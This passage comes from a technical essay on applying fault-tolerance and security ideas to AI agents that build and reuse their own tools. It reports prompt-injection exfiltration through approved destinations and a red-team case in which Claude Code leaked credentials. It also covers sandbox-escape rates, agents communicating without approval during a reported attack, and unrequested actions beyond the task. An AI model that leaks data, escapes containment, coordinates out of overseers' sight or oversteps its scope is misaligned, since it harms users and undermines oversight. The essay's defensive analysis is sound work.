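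Unlike the check that Shao and colleagues proposed, SafeEvolve's check at reuse relies mainly on a skill's record, so it responds to harm only after the harm has happened and been recognised. The synchronisation tool would have had a perfect record when the agent chose it for the live folder. To stop it, a reviewer would have to compare what the tool does with what the new task requires. The closest test of that so far is the safety reminder that Liu and colleagues gave their agents, which did little for most models. A separate reviewing model might do better than an agent reminding itself, but these experiments did not include one at reuse.

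If a bad tool gets past every check, good records make the damage easier to trace. Shao and colleagues recommend a permanent log of every change an agent makes to itself, along with saved versions that people can restore. The test software that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy built records which tools the agent created and used in each task. With such a record, someone who discovered version C's mistake could find every total it had produced. Deleting the tool would prevent new errors, but the old totals would stay in the user's tax forms until somebody corrected them. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also suggest that developers rerun a fixed set of tests before each release and hold the release back if stored tools have become less accurate, though they have not tried this on a working product.

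## Adversarial code: which assumptions of fault tolerance no longer hold

Version D of the invoice tool returns the right total and also sends the invoices to someone else. An agent might have written it by following planted instructions, or packaged it from a malicious open-source project. In both cases somebody chose the harmful behaviour. Fault tolerance methods rest on five assumptions that are usually reasonable for bugs but may not hold for deliberate harm.

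| Assumption | Methods that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Failures are visible | Supervisors, restarts, rollback after an error |
| Failures do not depend on the checks | Tests, acceptance tests, reviews of code |
| A restart gives a clean state | Restarts, resets to a known starting point |
| Isolated parts do not coordinate | Voting, second opinions from other models |
| Permitted channels carry only their intended use | Network rules, shared folders |

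A bug can violate one of these five assumptions by accident, and version C already fails without anyone noticing. Adversarial code may violate all five at once, because whoever selected it could look for behaviour that the fault-tolerance methods miss.

### Visible failures

Version D gives a supervisor nothing to respond to. Neither does Version C, but its wrong total may eventually conflict with the user's accounts. Version D's total matches the accounts, so checking it only increases the user's confidence in the tool, and the stolen copies are on a machine the user cannot inspect.

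Logs may not help either. Anthropic points out that when planted instructions make an agent send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised request. The company therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the model reads it, although this adds delay and misses some attacks.

An attacker can also create false signs of failure. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a service that runs on several servers, called replicas, and keeps working when an attacker controls some of them. It warns against using time limits to identify faulty replicas, because an attacker can delay a healthy one until the others exclude it. An ordinary supervisor has the same weakness because it kills any tool that misses its deadline. The attacker that Ma and colleagues considered also relies on a visible failure, making a protective service fail so that the agent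 carries on without it.

In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, Castro and Liskov later stopped relying on visible failures. A replica under an attacker's control may behave properly while the attacker takes over others, so their system restarts every replica on a schedule, including those that look healthy.

### Failures that depend on the checks

Suppose a bug affects 3% of invoice folders. The probability that it escapes 100 tests on randomly chosen folders is 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. A tool without the bug always passes, so 100 clean runs multiply the odds that the tool is free of this bug by about 21. Suppose instead that version D sends files only after testing has ended. It passes every test, just as a harmless tool would, so the odds that the tool is harmless stay the same no matter how many tests it passes.

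The calculation for recovery blocks, where c was the share of wrong results that the acceptance test catches, leads to the same conclusion. For a bug, c depends on how good the test is. But someone who knows the test can choose wrong results that it never catches, so c is zero and the system never runs the alternate program.

An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need to know how a check works. If a check misses each attempt with probability m, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − m)^k. Anthropic cites a benchmark of planted instructions in which about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7. Attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded about 5 to 6% of the time, at least fifty times as often. The model still did somewhat better than the 9.5% that the formula gives for independent attempts.

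Fixed rules can have the same weakness as tests. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on the security of the software that runs agents' actions. One of those papers found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 published lists of forbidden commands could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. A list of forbidden commands has to anticipate every harmful one. Listing permitted actions instead avoids this problem, because anything the list's author leaves out is blocked.

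### Clean restarts

Restarting version D only sends the invoices again. A restart removes an attacker only if it replaces everything the attacker could have changed, and Castro and Liskov's design shows how much that takes. Each replica needs three pieces of protected equipment:

- A timer that regularly hands control to a recovery program, and that an attacker cannot change without physical access.
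- Read-only memory that holds the recovery program and a digital fingerprint of the correct software.
- A separate chip that holds the replica's private key and signs messages without revealing it.

When the timer goes off, the recovery program saves the replica's data, checks the software against the fingerprint and reboots. If the software doesn't match, the program fetches a correct copy from the other replicas. The replica then replaces the keys it shares with others, because the attacker may have copied them. Its saved data may also be corrupt, so the other replicas limit what it can send until it has a state they can confirm. Castro and Liskov note that a system could relax these requirements if it only had to tolerate non-malicious faults.

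This scheme doesn't suit a generated tool well because the tool has no correct original. A fingerprint taken when the agent stored version D would show at every restart only that the code had not changed. Fetching another copy would help only if someone had reviewed that copy.

Harm can also survive a restart outside the tool library. Anthropic expects the problem to grow as agents keep more between sessions, including memories of past conversations, instruction files, attached folders and the saved state of scheduled jobs. An agent reloads these when it starts, so an instruction planted in any of them returns with each restart. Anthropic suggests that agents will need to screen this material at startup. Screening would help, but it brings back a check that an attacker can try to pass.

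### Parts that coordinate

When engineers compare several programs, they assume that a fault in one doesn't make the others more likely to fail in the same way. Adversarial programs can break this assumption by sharing a plan, exchanging messages, or following the same planted instructions without communicating.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes communicated without approval in July 2026, during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the attack only about a week later, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Agents that run separately may still communicate, so their separation is a weak reason to count their judgements as independent.

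Agents can also influence one another through channels their developers built. One agent may give a web page to a second agent, called a sub-agent, and ask for a short report. This can protect the main agent, because it receives a few structured facts and never sees the page. But Anthropic warns that a main agent may trust its sub-agent's report more than the page itself. The main agent is then more likely to follow planted instructions that survive into the report than if it had read them on the page.

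### Byzantine fault tolerance

Byzantine fault tolerance handles faulty components that send false information and coordinate with each other. It guarantees correct results from n components if at most f of them are faulty and n is at least 3f + 1, so tolerating one faulty component requires four in total.

Lamport and colleagues show why three participants are too few to tolerate one traitor. A commander orders two lieutenants to attack or retreat, and one of the three is a traitor. The first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant says the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell which of them is lying, because he would receive the same messages in either case. Unforgeable signatures would solve this problem for any number of traitors, because a lieutenant could no longer invent an order.

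Castro and Liskov use signatures and still need 3f + 1 replicas, because on the internet a replica that has failed looks the same as one whose messages are slow. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Up to f replicas may never answer, so the system must be able to act on n − f answers.
2. The replicas that did not answer may be healthy but slow, in which case f of the answers came from faulty replicas.
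3. That leaves n − 2f answers from healthy replicas, and these must outnumber the f faulty ones. So n − 2f > f, which means n > 3f.

With three replicas, one of them faulty, the system would have to act on two answers, one of which might be false. A fourth replica gives it three answers, at least two of them from healthy replicas. If at most f replicas are faulty, the user accepts a result once f + 1 replicas have returned it, because at least one of those must be healthy.

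None of this stops version D from leaking the invoices. Suppose an agent runs version D and three different invoice tools. All four return the same total and the agent rightly accepts it, but version D still leaks the invoices. Castro and Liskov acknowledge that their method does not protect privacy, since a faulty replica may leak what it knows. Running more tools can even make a leak more likely. If each tool independently has a 1% chance of leaking the invoices, running four instead of one raises the chance of a leak from 1% to 3.9%.

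The method also depends on f being a realistic limit on the number of faulty replicas. If four replicas each have an independent 1% chance of being faulty, the probability that two or more are faulty is about 0.06%. If they always fail together, it is 1%, the same as for a single replica. Castro and Liskov see little benefit in replication when failures are strongly correlated. They recommend giving each replica its own implementation, operating system, administrator password and administrator, to justify assuming that failures are independent under attack.

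Failures in tools written by copies of one model are far from independent. The copies have the same training and probably the same blind spots, and a document with planted instructions will affect all the copies that read it in much the same way. Adding more programs from the same model does not solve the problem, even for ordinary mistakes. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, groups of five programs from one model achieved only 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, slightly less than groups of three.

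Using several models helps, but perhaps less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, share an architecture, or are individually more accurate. Picking the most accurate models therefore also means picking models that tend to err together. Both studies measured accidental errors. Under attack, copies of one model could fail together even more often, while different models might differ more in which planted instructions they follow.

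Some designers exclude attackers from their fault model. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats a model's errors as incorrect but not adversarial, so it uses majority votes among 2f + 1 agents to tolerate f faults, or three agents for one fault. This is reasonable against version C if the errors are independent, but it rules out version D by assumption.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also objects that the standard model fixes the number of faulty components in advance. Among agents, that number can grow as one passes harmful instructions to the next. Castro and Liskov's scheduled restarts partly address this by tolerating any number of faults over a system's lifetime, provided fewer than a third of the replicas become faulty within a short period, such as a few minutes. Agents that exchange messages constantly could exceed that limit before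 the next restart.

Groups of agents may do better than the bound suggests. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), agents solving mathematical word problems still reached consensus when up to 85.7% of the group was malicious. This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem covers anything the faulty components might do and the experiment covered only particular kinds of misbehaviour. An honest agent can also reject a wrong answer by reworking the mathematical problem, but it has no similar way to find out whether another agent has copied the invoices.

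### Permitted channels

A network rule stops version D from sending the invoices to a destination that is not on the approved list. But if the user has approved a file-storage service for another task, version D could send the invoices there.

Anthropic describes a case, reported by an outside party, in which planted instructions led Claude Cowork to send a user's files out through an approved destination while the sandbox worked as designed. The company had thought of its approved list as a filter on destinations, but now suggests treating it as a grant of capabilities, because anything allowed to reach a site can use every function there. Its fix also checks whether a request belongs to the user's own session.

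This makes the list harder to write. It is fairly easy to tell whether a site is reputable, and a storage service may well be reputable. But the invoice tool's developer would also have to ask whether a stranger could receive data through the site, and many reputable services that accept uploads or comments make that possible.

### Least privilege

All five assumptions are about how code behaves. Limiting the code's authority works without these assumptions, because it limits how much the code can damage even if nobody detects an attempt to do harm.

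The principle of least privilege is to give each program only the access its task requires. The invoice tool needs only to read one folder and return a number. Castro and Liskov also rely on access limits where replication cannot help. A hostile user of their file system could write rubbish into a shared file, and the replicas would all agree to store it. The system therefore checks who each user is and refuses operations the user has no right to perform.

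Like sandbox rules, these limits are hard to set for a tool that does not exist yet, and version D may also be able to use a connection opened for exchange rates.

Code can also keep access it no longer needs. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that gives an agent temporary permissions for one part of a task and withdraws them when that part ends. This would prevent an invoice tool from keeping access to the folder after it finished, but version D could still misuse the access while it was running.

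All such limits also depend on the boundary that enforces them. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 escaped from containers with planted weaknesses in 56% of attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, announced less than five months later, escaped at least once in every task. The paper cites advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use at least a virtual machine, with a container inside it.

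### The confused deputy

A program that is not itself harmful can still misuse its legitimate authority if someone misleads it into acting on their behalf. Security researchers call such a program a "confused deputy". Agents are especially vulnerable because a user's request and the text of a document both reach the model as words, and nothing in the model reliably separates instructions from information.

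In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a request that would send out secret credentials, and Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 runs. This failure was nearly deterministic, so running the agent again would have offered almost no protection. Because all 25 runs used the same request, they are weak evidence of how often other requests would succeed.

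Anthropic checks the model for actions that depart from what the user wants. Here the user had supplied the request, so there was no departure to find. Anthropic concludes that only limits in the agent's environment would have worked, namely a rule that kept the credentials out of reach and a network rule that blocked the transfer.

Ordinary permissions are not enough here, because the employee was entitled to read those credentials and Claude was working with the employee's authority. A rule can determine whether an agent may perform a type of action, but not whether a particular action serves the purpose for which the agent has permission. Rashidi traces much of the literature to this gap. Giving the agent authority for each task separately narrows it. An agent that can access only the invoice folder cannot leak a password, however persuasive the request, though it could still be misled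 about the invoices.

### The confinement problem

The difficulty with the invoices is much older than AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a user who lets somebody else's program process private data and wants to prevent it from passing the data to anyone but the user. Lampson distinguishes three kinds of channel through which it might do so:

- A storage channel is something the program can write and another program can read, such as a shared file.
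- A legitimate channel is an output the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for its services, since the amount could carry information.
- A covert channel is something that nobody intended for communication. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, lists the load on the system and its power consumption as examples.

Total isolation would close these channels, but a program that can't use any other program or service is rarely useful. Any that it does use must also be trustworthy or confined. The same applies to the agent that calls the invoice tool. Even a perfect sandbox around the tool won't keep the invoice details private if the tool returns them in a long report and the agent emails that report to someone.

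The simplest partial solution is to keep credentials out of the sandbox, as Claude Cowork does. Cowork's virtual machine receives a temporary token with fewer rights, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own access. Code inside could misuse the token while it lasts, but it could not take the user's password. This approach can't protect data that the task needs, such as the invoices an invoice tool processes.

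Data of that kind requires egress control, which limits where data may go and in what form. Limiting the form can be very effective when a tool's output is small. If the invoice tool may return only a whole number below one million, each run can reveal at most about 20 bits, enough for two or three letters, whereas a page of free text could reveal a whole invoice. The limit must also cover repeated runs, because a tool that runs thousands of times can reveal a little each time. Restricting the form also rules out some useful outputs, such as a list of the invoices the tool could not read.

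Covert channels would remain, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. For most users of an invoice tool, these channels are a less pressing worry than an open network connection. To leak data through the load on the system, version D would need another program that could measure that load, whereas with a network connection it could send the data directly to anywhere in the world.

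### What researchers have not compared

The case for limiting authority is strong in principle, but research does not yet show which limits work best. Rashidi's survey includes five papers on isolation and six on access control, and none compares the two approaches on the same attacks. A developer cannot tell from these papers whether IsolateGPT would stop more attacks than a permission system such as PORTICO, or how much combining them would help.

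One permission system in the survey, the Open Agent Passport, reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero under a strict policy. That result assumes that attackers have not compromised the enforcement software, and it doesn't show how the system would perform against the attacks that other researchers used.

Only one of the 39 papers deals mainly with network egress, although both of the Anthropic cases were egress failures and Anthropic counts them among the incidents it learned the most from. The paper proposes limiting the detail in outgoing messages to what the task requires, so an agent might send a supplier the total owed but not every line of the accounts.

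Rashidi also finds that every enforcement system in the survey assumes whoever wrote the rules was honest and made no mistakes. This assumption is particularly doubtful when an agent writes its own tools. If the model that wrote version D also states which permissions the tool needs, it can request network access and give currency conversion as the reason. A person or a separate program would have to judge whether the request was justified.

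Rashidi's search was not exhaustive, and several categories in the survey contain only one paper, so some of the missing comparisons may exist elsewhere.

### Actions nobody requested

Some unwanted actions are neither bugs nor attacks. An agent asked to total the invoices might also rename the files to tidy them. The renaming code works correctly, and nobody chose it to cause harm. The user may not mind unless an accounting program uses the old names.

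One study in Rashidi's survey measured unrequested actions in about 7,500 runs, using 500 scenarios, four agent products and six models. When the researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do but left the tasks unchanged, the share of Claude Code's runs with unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. Rashidi takes this as a sign that the agent was responding to the sentence rather than working out the limits from the task.

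Stating the scope is therefore an easy precaution, but it is only an instruction, and an agent may overlook it in other circumstances. In one mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a second model reviews the agent's commands. It stops about 83% of overeager actions and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.

Limiting an agent's authority helps when the extra action needs access that the task does not. A read-only folder would prevent the agent from renaming the invoices, whatever its reason for doing so. But if the user had asked it to correct the invoices, it would need write access, which would probably also let it rename them. Rashidi found no access-control paper that addresses this problem and proposes replaying the recorded actions against existing permission systems to see how many they would stop.
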